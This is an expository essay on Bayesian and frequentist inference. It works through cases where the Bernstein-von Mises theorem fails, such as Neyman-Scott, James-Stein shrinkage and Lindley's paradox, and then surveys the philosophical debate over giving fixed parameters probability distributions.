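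With 7,000 heads in 10,000 throws and a flat prior, Katsevich's bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.017, and the actual distance is about 0.002. With 70 heads in 100 throws the bound does not apply, although the actual distance is only about 0.02. The bound is loose, as is usual for bounds that cover many models.

A small total variation distance does not ensure that the means agree. If 1% of the posterior probability lies 1,000 standard errors from the rest, the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the mean moves by 10 standard errors. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, therefore also derived bounds on the errors in the posterior mean and variance. An analyst can compute these bounds from the data without knowing the true parameter, and they hold even if the model is wrong.

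### A prior that excludes the truth

If an analyst gives a range of values zero prior probability, its posterior probability is also zero whatever the data, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Suppose that the coin's true chance of heads is 0.7, but the analyst is certain that it cannot exceed 0.6 and uses a flat prior from 0 to 0.6. After 1,000 throws with 700 heads, the posterior has about 99% of its probability between 0.59 and 0.60, and none near the true value.

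Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, describes the general behaviour for models and priors whose logarithms are concave. The posterior concentrates on the allowed value whose distribution is closest to the true one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is no longer normal, and it narrows faster than usual. In the coin example, it decays roughly exponentially away from 0.6, with a typical width proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If the true value lies exactly at the edge of the allowed range, the posterior approaches a normal curve with the forbidden side cut off.

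This failure comes from the assumption rather than from Bayes' theorem, since an analyst who maximised the likelihood only over values up to 0.6 would also report 0.6. Users of maximum likelihood have less reason to impose such a limit, because the method doesn't require a prior for θ. Bayesians usually guard against the failure by giving some prior probability, however small, to everything that is logically possible.

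### A new mean with every pair

Suppose a laboratory measures each of 1,000 blood samples twice to estimate its instrument's precision. Every sample has its own unknown true level, and the errors are normal with a variance of 4. This is an example of Neyman and Scott's problem. Each new sample adds two measurements and one unknown mean, so the number of parameters grows with the data and the theorem does not apply.

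With only two measurements, the maximum likelihood estimate of a variance averages half the true value. Pooling many such pairs does not help, because each pair has its own estimated mean and falls short by the same factor on average. If the true variance is 4, the pooled estimate settles on 2. With 1,000 pairs, the curvature of the log-likelihood gives a standard error of about 0.06, and adding more pairs makes the standard error smaller but leaves the estimate near 2.

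A Bayesian analysis can avoid this error. With a flat prior on every mean and on the logarithm of the variance, the analyst adds up the posterior over all values of the 1,000 means. The posterior mean of the variance is then the sum of the squared distances from each pair's average (about 4,000) divided by 998, or about 4. Jeffreys's general rule reproduces the error, as Ghosh's calculation shows, because its prior includes a factor of 1/σ for each unknown mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Adding up over each mean multiplies the posterior by σ, which cancels that factor, so the posterior settles on 2. The peak of the joint posterior is also wrong, and *RKL* (2017) contrasts its failure with the success of the posterior expectation.

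Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, attributes the failure to the model. No method can estimate the individual means precisely from two measurements per sample, and Spanos argues that maximum likelihood was never meant for models in which the number of parameters grows with the data. The remedy is to model only the difference within each pair, divided by √2. The unknown mean cancels, leaving a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the variance we want. The maximum likelihood estimate of that variance converges to 4.

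This repair is valid and gives the same answer as restricted maximum likelihood. But it relies on a subtraction that removes the means, and many models have no equivalent step. The example is evidence against maximising either the likelihood or the posterior over many parameters at once, and against Jeffreys's general rule. The full posterior performs well here if the prior is suitable.

### Many means and the sum of their squares

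The full posterior does worse in a problem that Charles Stein raised in 1959. Suppose we measure n unknown means μ₁, …, μₙ once each, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and want the sum of their squares. This sum could measure how much 100 genes affect a trait in total.

A measurement x with mean μ has an average square of μ² + 1, because the error adds its variance of 1. Plugging the n measurements into the sum of the squared means therefore overstates that sum by n on average. With a flat prior, the posterior for each mean is normal, centred on x with variance 1, so the posterior average of μ² is x² + 1. The Bayesian estimate of the sum is therefore higher by another n, and overstates it by 2n on average.

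If each of the 100 genes has an effect of 1 or −1, the true sum of squares is 100. The plug-in estimate averages 200 and the posterior mean averages 300. The variance formula in *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) gives a posterior standard deviation of about 32, so the true sum is about six standard deviations below the posterior mean. As the number of genes grows, the posterior for the average square narrows around a value 2 above the true one.

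Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) explain in *Overall Objective Priors* that the same prior is sensible for each mean on its own. They warn that replacing it with a very wide but proper prior, such as a normal prior with variance 1,000 on every mean, gives nearly the same answer. That prior seems to express ignorance about each mean, but it strongly implies that the squares of 100 means add up to about 100,000.

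Frequentists and Bayesians can both correct the estimate. A frequentist subtracts n from the sum of the squared measurements. A Bayesian can give all the means a common normal prior centred on zero and estimate its variance from the data. For example, if the measurements have an average square of 2, measurement error accounts for 1, which leaves a prior variance of 1. With the variance estimated this way, the posterior mean of the sum of the squared means equals the frequentist estimate exactly. The failure is therefore an argument against flat priors on many parameters, which in this problem overestimated the sum by twice as much as plugging in the maximum likelihood estimates did.

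### Eighteen baseball players

A common prior can also improve the estimates of the separate means. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 professional baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of at-bats that produce a hit, so each early average is also the maximum likelihood estimate of the player's ability.

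The 18 averages had a mean of 0.265 and a standard deviation of 0.070. If all 18 players had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.066, so most of the spread was luck. The James–Stein estimator, named after Stein and Willard James, pulls each average towards the group's:

prediction = group mean + c × (player's average − group mean),

with c = 1 − (18 − 3) × V/S. Here V is the variance due to chance, 0.0043, and S is the sum of the squared distances from the group mean, 0.082. This gives c = 0.21, so the prediction keeps about a fifth of each player's distance from the group. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) describes a version by Efron and Morris that first converts the averages to the angle on which the Jeffreys prior is flat, which makes the chance variation about the same for every player.

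*Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) reports total squared prediction errors of 0.086 for the early averages and 0.027 for James–Stein. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010) states the general theorem that, with four or more means and normal errors of equal variance, the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true means are.

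The formula is nearly what a Bayesian would get from a normal prior on ability, with the prior's mean and spread estimated from the players' data. This approach is called empirical Bayes. But the theorem is frequentist, so it counts against maximum likelihood by the standard of those who use it.

This comparison uses total error, however, and the estimate for a single player can be worse. Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the group, had an early average of 0.400. James–Stein predicted 0.294, and he hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. The prediction was 0.052 too low, almost as far off as the early average, which was 0.054 too high. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him as a hard case. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* warns that a low total error can hide poor results for unusual people.

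Players also seldom have equal numbers of at-bats, and a player with few at-bats needs more shrinkage than one with many. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008) develops formulas for this case.

If the same 18 players each had more and more at-bats, V would fall towards zero, c would approach 1 and the two answers would come to agree, as the theorem implies. Adding more players with 45 at-bats each would not make the answers agree, because each player would still have only 45.

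### Infinitely many parameters

When a problem has infinitely many parameters from the start, a prior can keep giving wrong answers however many data there are, even if it doesn't obviously rule anything out. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed this in 1986 with an example in which measurements scatter symmetrically around an unknown centre and the shape of the scatter is also unknown. The analyst gives the shape a Dirichlet process prior, a standard choice that generates random distributions around a chosen starting curve, here the Cauchy curve. This prior gives some probability to shapes near any symmetric distribution.

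The posterior for the centre nevertheless behaves almost as if the errors were Cauchy. Suppose every error is close to either 3 or −3, with equal chances. A Cauchy likelihood for such data has two peaks, at √(3² − 1) = 2.83 on either side of the true centre. If 510 of 1,000 errors are positive and 490 negative, each of the 20 extra positive errors multiplies the odds of the upper peak by about 34. The posterior odds in its favour are then more than 10³⁰ to one, although the average of the 1,000 measurements is off by only about 0.06. As more data arrive, the majority switches between positive and negative errors again and again, and the posterior keeps jumping between the two peaks, neither of which is at the true centre.

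Maximum likelihood does not solve this problem either. If the shape can be any symmetric distribution, the likelihood is equally high at the midpoint of every pair of measurements, and 1,000 measurements give about 500,000 midpoints. Savage's remark understated the difficulty, because in this example the prior's influence never disappears.

Credible intervals can differ from confidence intervals even when the posterior for a quantity becomes normal, as in an infinite-dimensional case that Katsevich cites. However, *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) proves versions of the theorem, with explicit error bounds, for problems in which the analyst wants to estimate a few quantities and the rest of the model is very large. These results hold only under conditions that tie the prior to the model, so the analyst has to check those conditions case by case.

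### Lindley's paradox

The theorem also assumes that the prior is smooth near the truth, so it does not cover the prior needed to test whether a coin is exactly fair, which puts a lump of probability on that single value. Suppose the prior gives probability one half to the coin being fair and spreads the other half evenly over chances of heads from 0 to 1. Dennis Lindley pointed out in 1957 that a significance test can then reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair even when the posterior strongly favours it.

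| Result | Two-sided p-value | Posterior probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 61 heads in 100 | 0.035 | 0.42 |
| 5,099 heads in 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.92 |
| 500,990 heads in 1,000,000 | 0.048 | 0.99 |

All three results are significant at the 5% level, but the largest sample strongly favors a fair coin. A fair coin gives exactly 5,099 heads in 10,000 tosses with probability 0.00112. If the coin is unfair and every θ is equally probable, every number of heads from 0 to 10,000 has the same probability, 1/10,001. The result is therefore about 11 times as probable if the coin is fair. The value θ = 0.5099 makes the data about seven times as probable as θ = 0.5 does, but the alternative also includes values such as 0.2 and 0.9, which make the data almost impossible.

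Both methods put θ near 0.51 if the coin is unfair, but they conflict over whether it is fair. The conflict arises when results stay about two standard errors from one half however large the sample, and a fair coin produces results at least that extreme 5% of the time. If the true chance is 0.51, a million throws would give a result about 20 standard errors from one half, and both methods would reject fairness.

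This is a reason not to use a fixed 5% threshold, which rejects a true hypothesis just as often with a million throws as with a hundred. A frequentist can avoid that by tightening the threshold as the sample grows. But the posterior has a weakness too, because it depends on the prior under the alternative. If the alternative spreads its probability evenly from 0.45 to 0.55 instead of from 0 to 1, its density there is ten times as high, and the probability of fairness after 5,099 heads falls from 0.92 to 0.53. More throws would not remove that factor of ten. In a test of an exact value, the prior under the alternative matters at every sample size, and choosing a vague one in effect favours the exact value.

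### When the model is wrong

The true distribution belonged to the model in all these examples except the one whose prior excluded the truth. When it does not belong to the model, the maximum likelihood estimate and the posterior still usually settle on the same value, the one whose distribution is closest to the true one. But the posterior's width no longer matches how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

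*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the version of the theorem for misspecified models, which Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved in 2012. Let D be the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the closest parameter value, with its sign reversed, and let V be the variance of the slope there. With one parameter, the posterior variance approaches 1/D, while the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate over repeated samples approaches V/D², called the sandwich variance. If the model is correct, V equals D and the two variances agree.

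Suppose a clerk enters every throw twice, so that 50 real throws with 35 heads look like 70 heads in 100. The closest value is still the true θ, but the records contain only 50 independent throws, so V is twice D. The posterior from the 100 records has a standard deviation of about 0.045, while the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.065. In large samples, a 95% credible interval then contains the true value only 83% of the time. If the clerk entered every throw ten times, it would do so only 46% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

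*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) points out that the error can also go the other way. If half of the throws come from a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads and half from a fair coin, the share of heads varies less than the model assumes, and 95% intervals contain the closest value, 0.7, about 97% of the time. But 0.7 is not the chance of heads for either coin, so even correct coverage would be of little use to someone who cares about one of the coins.

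The ordinary standard error of maximum likelihood is wrong in the same way, since it too comes from the curvature alone. A frequentist can easily correct it by estimating V and D from the data and reporting the sandwich variance. The analyst does not have to know what is wrong with the model, but for the clerk's records the estimate of V is correct only if the analyst knows which entries belong together.

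A Bayesian can correct for this by raising the likelihood to a power before applying Bayes' theorem. For the clerk's records, a power of one half undoes the double counting. Bochkina reviews several ways of choosing the power and explains that one cannot just give it a prior and learn it like any other parameter. The best choice also depends on whether the aim is prediction or estimation. With several parameters, a single power widens the posterior by the same factor in every direction, so it may correct one interval and spoil another. Bochkina also cites a proof that, for estimation in large samples, an artificial normal posterior with the sandwich variance has a lower risk than the ordinary posterior.

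These methods do not follow from Bayes' theorem, so a Bayesian who adopts them can no longer read the posterior directly as probability given the data. The alternative is to enlarge the model, for example by adding a parameter for the correlation between neighbouring records. The ordinary posterior then has the right width, but only if the analyst anticipated that particular error.

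## Can a fixed quantity have a probability distribution?

After 7 heads in 10 throws, a flat prior gives a probability of 0.887 that the coin favours heads. But the coin's chance of heads is a fixed number that either is or isn't above one half. Some statisticians therefore conclude that the 0.887 describes nothing, while others think it describes exactly what we can learn from ten throws.

### Neyman's objection

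Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, made the objection precise by defining probability as a proportion. The probability that an object in a set has some property is the share of the set that has it. A random variable is a quantity that takes different values for different members of the set. If a quantity has the same value for every member, the probability that it lies between two given limits is either 0 or 1.

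His examples were the 1000th decimal of π and the average income of Londoners in 1935. Nobody had yet calculated the digit, which is 9, and finding the average income would have taken a lot of work, but both were fixed. The probability that the average income lay between £100 and £300 was therefore 0 or 1, though nobody could tell which without finding the income.

The answer changes if we introduce a random procedure. If we pick a decimal place of π at random, the digit there is a random variable, and the digit in the 1000th place is one of its possible values. Similarly, we could model how incomes fluctuate from year to year and treat the 1935 average as one observation of a random variable.

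Neyman accepted Bayes' theorem as mathematics but thought it rarely applied in practice. Parameters are usually unknown constants, for which a prior "has no meaning". Even when a parameter is a random variable, its distribution is usually unknown. A flat prior does not help, because the resulting posterior need not match any frequency.

Neyman applied the same rule to his own confidence intervals. Once a sample has given limits of 1 and 2, the probability that the true value lies between them is again 0 or 1. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows roughly how often the bank will win over many games. Knowing where the ball stopped in one game does not help the owner guess how the gamblers bet.

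*The Bayesian statistical paradigm* presents the objection as a short argument. Giving a fixed feature of the world a probability other than 0 or 1 is a category mistake, and parameters are fixed features of the world, so they should not have such probabilities. The argument depends on the unstated premise that probability measures only physical randomness, not a person's uncertainty.

Neyman acknowledged this premise. He thought that several theories of probability were legitimate, as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry both are, and that choosing between them was partly a matter of taste. He named Jeffreys's theory as one in which the probability for the London income could take any value between 0 and 1. Neyman's argument therefore shows that a posterior for a constant is not a frequency of that constant's values, but it leaves open whether the posterior has another meaning.

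The frequency definition also has trouble with single events. A coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, just as the London income was already fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general difficulty the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and in the narrowest class, the one containing only that event, the frequency is 0 or 1. A strict frequentist has to say that the probability of one half belongs to the throwing procedure, not the covered coin.

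### Fisher and Feller: priors that rest on frequencies

Fisher also defined probability as a frequency. In 1922 he wrote that a one-sixth chance of throwing a five means that exactly one sixth of an imagined infinite number of throws would be fives. But he still allowed a parameter to have a distribution in some cases. *Inverse Probability* (Fisher, 1930) supposes that the population under study was drawn at random from a "super-population" whose make-up we know. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the parameter lies in any range, and Fisher called this "a perfectly direct argument".

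Genetics provides cases of this kind. Suppose a woman's mother carries the gene for haemophilia, so the woman had a 1/2 chance of inheriting it. If she did, each of her sons has a 1/2 chance of having the disease. She has two sons, and neither has it. Ignoring new mutations, the probability that she carries the gene is

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5.

She has either carried the gene since conception or never carried it. The 1/5 can still be read as a frequency, because about one in five women with the same family history and two healthy sons are carriers.

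Fisher objected to using Bayes' theorem when the super-population is unknown and the analyst therefore assumes it is flat. That choice seemed to him as arbitrary as any other, and it depends on the scale used for the parameter. He also tried to explain why mathematicians as able as Laplace and Gauss had made this mistake. He thought that because probability can express some uncertain judgments exactly, and no other mathematics of uncertainty existed, people assumed it must also be able to express uncertain judgments about causes.

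Fisher offered likelihood as a second "numerical measure of rational belief", suited to judgments about parameters. Unlike the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives, likelihoods cannot be added. He compared the likelihood of "A or B" to "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which has no value until we know which man is meant.

The probabilist William Feller made a similar complaint in his 1950 textbook, writing that a quality control engineer has to judge a single machine and has no interest in an endless collection of machines it might have come from. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, of which 900 spoil 2% of their items and 100 spoil 20%. If an engineer picks a machine at random and finds that 2 of its 10 items are spoiled, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.69 that it is one of the bad ones. If the factory has only one machine and no records of others, the engineer has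 no proportions like these to start from.

Gelman and Robert (2010), in *Not only defended but also applied*, reply that Feller reversed the two schools, because a Bayesian calculates probabilities from the data on one particular machine, while a frequentist's guarantee covers an imagined series of repetitions. They also suspect that many engineers do measure several machines. These are fair points, but the calculation for a single machine still needs a prior, and Feller was right that nothing about the machine supplies one.

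### A distribution that describes knowledge

Bayesians usually reply to Neyman that the distribution describes what someone knows about the constant. Gelman and Robert write that parameters are typically fixed, and that Bayesians treat only the knowledge about them as random. One of their examples is Hubble's constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. No one could plausibly imagine a random process that generated it. A posterior for Hubble's constant covers a range of values because the measurements don't determine the exact value, and it narrows when the measurements improve. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes said that the probability, not the constant, is distributed over the possible values.

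The term "random variable" makes it harder to see that a fixed quantity can have a probability distribution. In modern mathematics, the term means a quantity with probabilities assigned to ranges of its values. The quantity need not vary or result from chance. Gelman and Robert concede that many Bayesians have confused matters by describing parameters as random.

Lindley's *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) argues from simpler principles that knowledge obeys the rules of probability, which Fisher thought people had merely assumed. Lindley measures uncertainty against an urn with N balls, of which R are red. If you find a statement exactly as uncertain as the drawing of a red ball, your uncertainty about it is R/N. The statement can be about anything, including a constant of nature. Proportions of balls add and multiply as probabilities do, so uncertainties measured against them should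 too. On this view, probabilities for parameters follow from the principles, and people do not have to assume that parameters are random.

Lindley also describes a scoring argument by Bruno de Finetti, which can be applied to Neyman's example. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to the statement that the average London income was above £200, and 0.6 to the statement that it was £200 or less. The penalty for each statement is the squared difference between the stated number and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. One statement is true and the other false, so the total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Someone who says 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is lower whatever the income was. De Finetti showed that for any set of numbers that breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them is certain to get a lower total penalty.

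These arguments apply to fixed quantities as well as to coin throws, so they answer the objection that a probability for a constant is meaningless. But they assume a person is willing to express uncertainty about each statement as a single number, so they do not prove that everyone must have such a probability. Peter Walley rejected that assumption and built a system with two numbers, an upper and a lower probability. Lindley thought the extra complication unnecessary.

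The arguments also do not determine which probabilities to assign. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two statements about income are as coherent as 0.5 and 0.5. Lindley accepts this. He holds that a probability always depends on who is assigning it and what that person knows, and that apparent objectivity in science is the agreement people reach as data accumulate.

Neyman's digit of π is a harder case for this reply than a physical constant. The digit follows logically from the definition of π, and the rules of probability give every logical consequence a probability of 1. Strictly, a coherent person would already have to be certain that the digit is 9. This problem doesn't arise for Hubble's constant, which can only be found by measurement.

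The philosopher Deborah Mayo raises a different objection. In *Does statistics have an ontology?*, she finds "the modeler's uncertainty" one of the least clear ideas in Bayesian modelling. She thinks we can measure how well a claim about a fixed parameter has stood up to tests, but that such measures do not obey the rules of probability. For instance, two tosses of a coin don't test well either the claim that it favours heads or the claim that it doesn't, so both could score badly, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. That is a reason to report how severely we have tested a claim, but it isn't obviously a reason against also reporting how much credence the claim deserves, which is a different question.

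### What goes wrong without such distributions

Lindley's practical argument concerns the gravitational constant, G. Physicists measure it many times in one laboratory, take the average, and calculate a standard error from how much the measurements differ. Lindley reports that later estimates of G usually fall outside the confidence limits of earlier ones. Measurements from the same laboratory share a bias, and repeating them does not reveal it.

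Suppose a laboratory takes 100 measurements, each with a random error of standard deviation 1, so the standard error of their average is 0.1. If the measurements also share a bias that could easily be as large as 0.5, and we describe that bias by a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, the total uncertainty is √(0.01 + 0.25), or 0.51, about five times the standard error. The bias is a fixed quantity with no frequency within the experiment, so an analyst who treats probabilities only as frequencies cannot assign it one. A frequentist can report a separate allowance for bias, but has no rule for combining it with the standard error unless the bias also gets a distribution. The Bayesian interval is reliable only if the judgment about the size of the bias is sound.

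Gelman and Robert describe the opposite mistake, reading a long-run guarantee as a probability about one case. Their example is the doomsday argument. If we list everyone who will ever live in order of birth, 95% of them are outside the first and last 2.5%. So if everyone claimed that the total would be between 1.03 and 40 times their own position in the list, 95% would be right. If about 100 billion people have been born so far, someone born today would claim that fewer than 4 trillion people will ever live.

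Gelman and Robert point out that this is a confidence interval. It is right for 95% of people on average but wrong for all of the earliest 2.5%, so someone who knows that they live early in history should not give it a probability of 95%. Neyman would have agreed that the interval has no such probability once someone has calculated it. To say how probable the claim is for us, we would need a prior that reflects what else we know.

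### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti questioned whether we need an unknown chance at all. He held that every probability is a degree of belief, so a coin's "unknown chance of heads" itself needed explaining. He started from a person's beliefs about the throws alone. A person regards a sequence of throws as exchangeable if the probability they give to a particular series of results depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, so that heads-heads-tails gets the same probability as heads-tails-heads. The throws need not be independent, since the person can still take a run of heads as a sign of more to come.

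Suppose someone regards an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes as exchangeable, however many of them we consider. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one probability distribution F, on the numbers from 0 to 1, for which

P(a particular order of h heads and t tails) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dF(θ)

for every h and t. The integral runs from 0 to 1 and averages θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ over F. That is the likelihood of the coin, averaged over a prior. Someone who has never thought about a chance of heads, but who considers the order of the throws irrelevant, therefore bets exactly like someone with a coin model and a prior. F is also that person's distribution for the share of heads in the long run.

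This holds because, given the total number of heads in the first N throws, the person considers every order equally probable. The first few throws are therefore like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls labelled heads or tails. When N is very large, putting each ball back would make almost no difference, so the first few throws behave like independent throws of a coin whose chance of heads is the share of heads in the urn. The person's uncertainty about that share provides the distribution, which approaches F as N grows.

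The Pólya urn illustrates the theorem. It starts with two balls, one labelled heads and one tails. After each random draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same label. The probability of drawing heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and that of heads, tails, heads is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Sequences with the same numbers of heads and tails always have the same probability. These are also the probabilities for a coin with a flat prior on θ, its probability of heads, because the average of θ²(1 − θ) over θ from 0 to 1 is 1/12.

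Nothing in the urn has a fixed, unknown chance of heads from the start. The share of heads settles at a value that the draws themselves determine as they accumulate. The theorem therefore shows that a person with certain beliefs about the data can reason as if the world contained a constant for the prior to describe, but it does not prove that such a constant exists.

The theorem also does not determine the prior, since two people who both think the order irrelevant can have quite different distributions F. Nor does it require a prior from a frequentist who says that the throws are independent with a fixed, unknown chance θ. This person gives the probability of two heads in a row as θ², with no numerical value, and so has made no judgment about the sequence that the theorem could convert into a prior. Lindley sees exchangeability as the link between the schools, because a Bayesian who judges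 the data exchangeable makes the same assumption about them as the frequentist, and then adds a distribution for the parameter.

The judgment can also be wrong, as in Laplace's sunrise calculation. Gelman and Robert blame its model of the sunrises more than its flat prior, because the prior enters the calculation once, while the model enters again for every day.

The theorem also requires an infinite sequence, though it is nearly right for short stretches of long finite ones. Suppose an urn holds one ball labelled heads and one labelled tails, and we draw both. The orders heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but two heads are impossible. No prior on a coin's probability of heads, θ, can reproduce this. The probability of two heads would be the average of θ², which is zero only if θ is certain to be zero, and then heads could never come up.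 With 500 balls of each kind, the probability that the first two draws are both heads is 0.24975, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin.

### Parameters that someone did draw at random

Some parameters meet Fisher's condition, and the oldest example is the table in Bayes's essay. Bayes described a "square table" so level that a ball has "the same probability that it rests upon any one equal part" as on any other (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Bayes, Thomas*). Where the first ball stops determines θ, and the later throws provide the data.

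If we played the whole game many times, throwing the first ball afresh each time, and kept only the games in which the later ball stopped on the chosen side 7 times in 10, θ would be above one half in 88.7% of them. A frequentist can accept this number because it is a frequency across games. In any one game, though, the line is fixed once drawn, so Neyman would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any claim about its position.

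Medical treatments are a less clear-cut example. Van Zwet and co-workers estimated a prior from more than 20,000 trials, treating the effect in a new trial as a draw from the effects in earlier ones. But researchers choose treatments rather than drawing them at random, and an analyst has to decide which earlier trials are relevant.

Suppose the effects in all earlier trials have a standard deviation of one standard error. An estimate two standard errors above zero then gives, as before, a 92% probability of a positive effect. If the analyst instead uses only trials of similar drugs, whose effects are twice as spread out, the probability is 96% and the best estimate of the effect rises from 1 to 1.6 standard errors. Both priors come from real frequencies but give different results, so the Bayesian also faces the reference class problem.

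Mayo makes a similar point about the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who suggested that scientists might one day find out how often hypotheses of a given type are true. Scientists could count over many different sets of hypotheses, and it isn't clear why the share of true ones in any set should affect how strong the evidence is for a particular one. Still, Mayo thinks that in most examples imagining a random process that generated the parameter is better than appealing to the modeller's uncertainty.

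### A fixed value and a random stand-in

In *An Exploration of Parameter Duality in Statistical Inference*, Thornton and Xie (2023) argue that both frequentists and Bayesians use two versions of a parameter. One is the fixed value that generated the data, and the other is a random stand-in that describes our uncertainty about that value. They think students learn the contrast between the schools wrongly, since textbooks often say that a parameter is fixed for frequentists and random for Bayesians.

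In Bayes's table example, the fixed value is the place where the first ball stopped, and the stand-in is the position the second player imagines, which has a prior and then a posterior. Frequentists also use a stand-in when they simulate. After 7 heads in 10 throws, a computer can generate many sets of ten throws from a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads and record the share of heads in each. These shares vary around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.145. The analyst uses this spread to judge how far the real estimate is likely to be from the true value. The posterior from a flat prior has a standard deviation of 0.131, which serves the same purpose.

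So Bayesians who give a constant a probability distribution are not claiming that it varies. Thornton and Xie quote Berger, Bernardo and Sun, who say that a distribution for a parameter describes uncertainty about its true value, not variability in the parameter. But the two schools can agree on this and still disagree about whether the stand-in's distribution gives probabilities for the fixed value. Thornton and Xie would judge any such distribution by whether it is calibrated, meaning that it does not systematically mislead people who use it repeatedly.

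### Fifty players at one table

They support that standard with a game on Bayes's table. The first ball stops 0.34 of the way across, and only the first player knows where. In 14 throws, the second ball stops short of that point 3 times. Two other players each calculate a 95% credible interval for the first ball's position, using different priors. The last row below adds the flat prior, which neither player used.

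| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 2) | Beta(3.5, 13) | 0.21 | 0.058 to 0.432 |
| Beta(3, 2) | Beta(6, 13) | 0.32 | 0.133 to 0.535 |
| Flat | Beta(4, 12) | 0.25 | 0.078 to 0.481 |

Both players' intervals contain 0.34, so the disagreement does no harm here. But Thornton and Xie point out that if θ were the efficacy of a new drug, it could matter a good deal that only one interval includes 0.5. They see no agreed way to choose between the two posteriors without asking how often such intervals contain the true value.

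For the table, there is a way to choose the prior, because a level table implies the flat prior, which both players ignored. The objection is much stronger for a drug, where nothing comparable determines the prior. Lindley would answer that the players hold different opinions and that more data will bring them together. With 30 successes in 140 throws, their posterior means would be 0.21 and 0.23, but this helps little if someone must decide after 14 throws.

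In a second version of the game, 50 players share the prior Beta(0.5, 5), and each sees a separate set of 14 throws. Thornton and Xie report that a few players miss the true position, although all used the same procedure. They criticize Bayesian inference for ignoring data that might have occurred but did not.

Some misses are inevitable, since 95% confidence intervals also miss about one time in twenty. The important question is how often misses happen, which we can calculate exactly for this game by adding up the probabilities of the results whose interval misses the true position.

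| True position | Intervals that contain it, Beta(0.5, 5) prior | Intervals that contain it, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 96% |
| 0.34 | 90% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 96% |

At 0.34, about 5 of the 50 players should miss with the prior they used, and about 2 with the flat prior. The shared prior gives more probability to positions near one edge, so players who use it miss too often when the ball stops near the other. The prior is at fault, since Bayes' theorem with a flat prior is well calibrated at all three positions. But a player could not detect the problem from the posterior alone.

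### Gelman on frequency checks

In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, Gelman (2026) takes up an idea from a 1984 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin, that Bayesian methods produce inferences and frequentist methods evaluate them. An analyst can calculate a posterior interval and then ask how often intervals calculated the same way would contain the true value. Gelman calls frequentist evaluation "the only game in town" for comparing methods.

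On average, 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true value 95% of the time if the parameter values come from the prior and the data come from the model. If the first ball's position really followed Beta(0.5, 5), it would usually be near the edge, where the intervals do well, and 95% of them would be right overall. Because this check can never fail, it can't show whether the prior is a good one. Gelman recommends checks under other assumptions, such as a particular reasonable parameter value, a different distribution of values or a different model of the data. The table of results above is a check of this kind. The 45% matters to anyone who knows that the table the ball rolls on is level, because a position near 0.8 is then as probable as one near 0.1.

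Gelman, however, does not ask for good performance at every possible parameter value and says he doesn't care about worst cases. He also dislikes procedures that guard against all effects being exactly zero, a possibility he considers generally irrelevant. Many frequentists want a guarantee that holds whatever the true value is. One reader of the post remarked that in some hard cases no Bayesian method provides this guarantee, so the analyst has to choose between the guarantee and a Bayesian method. The flat prior does not provide it for satellite collisions. Bayesians can use frequencies to check their work without agreeing that probability is a frequency, but the schools differ over which parameter values the check should cover.

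### What if no member of the model is true?

Often a parameter has no true value, although everyone in this dispute so far has assumed that it does. For instance, when half of the throws came from a fair coin and half from a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, the posterior settled near 0.7, which is neither coin's chance of heads. No population of heights is exactly normal either. An analyst who knows that every member of a model is false seems to be giving a probability of 95% to a range of values, none of which is true. We normally read the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is true, but scientists often work with hypotheses that they know to be false. The philosopher Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem.

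One solution is to treat the posterior as conditional on the model, so that it gives the probability that θ lies in a range if the model holds. Lindley uses the same notation for conditions a person knows and conditions the person only supposes, and he thinks it "unsound to refer to the true model". Conditioning on the model makes the probability meaningful, but it doesn't explain why someone who rejects the model should act on the result.

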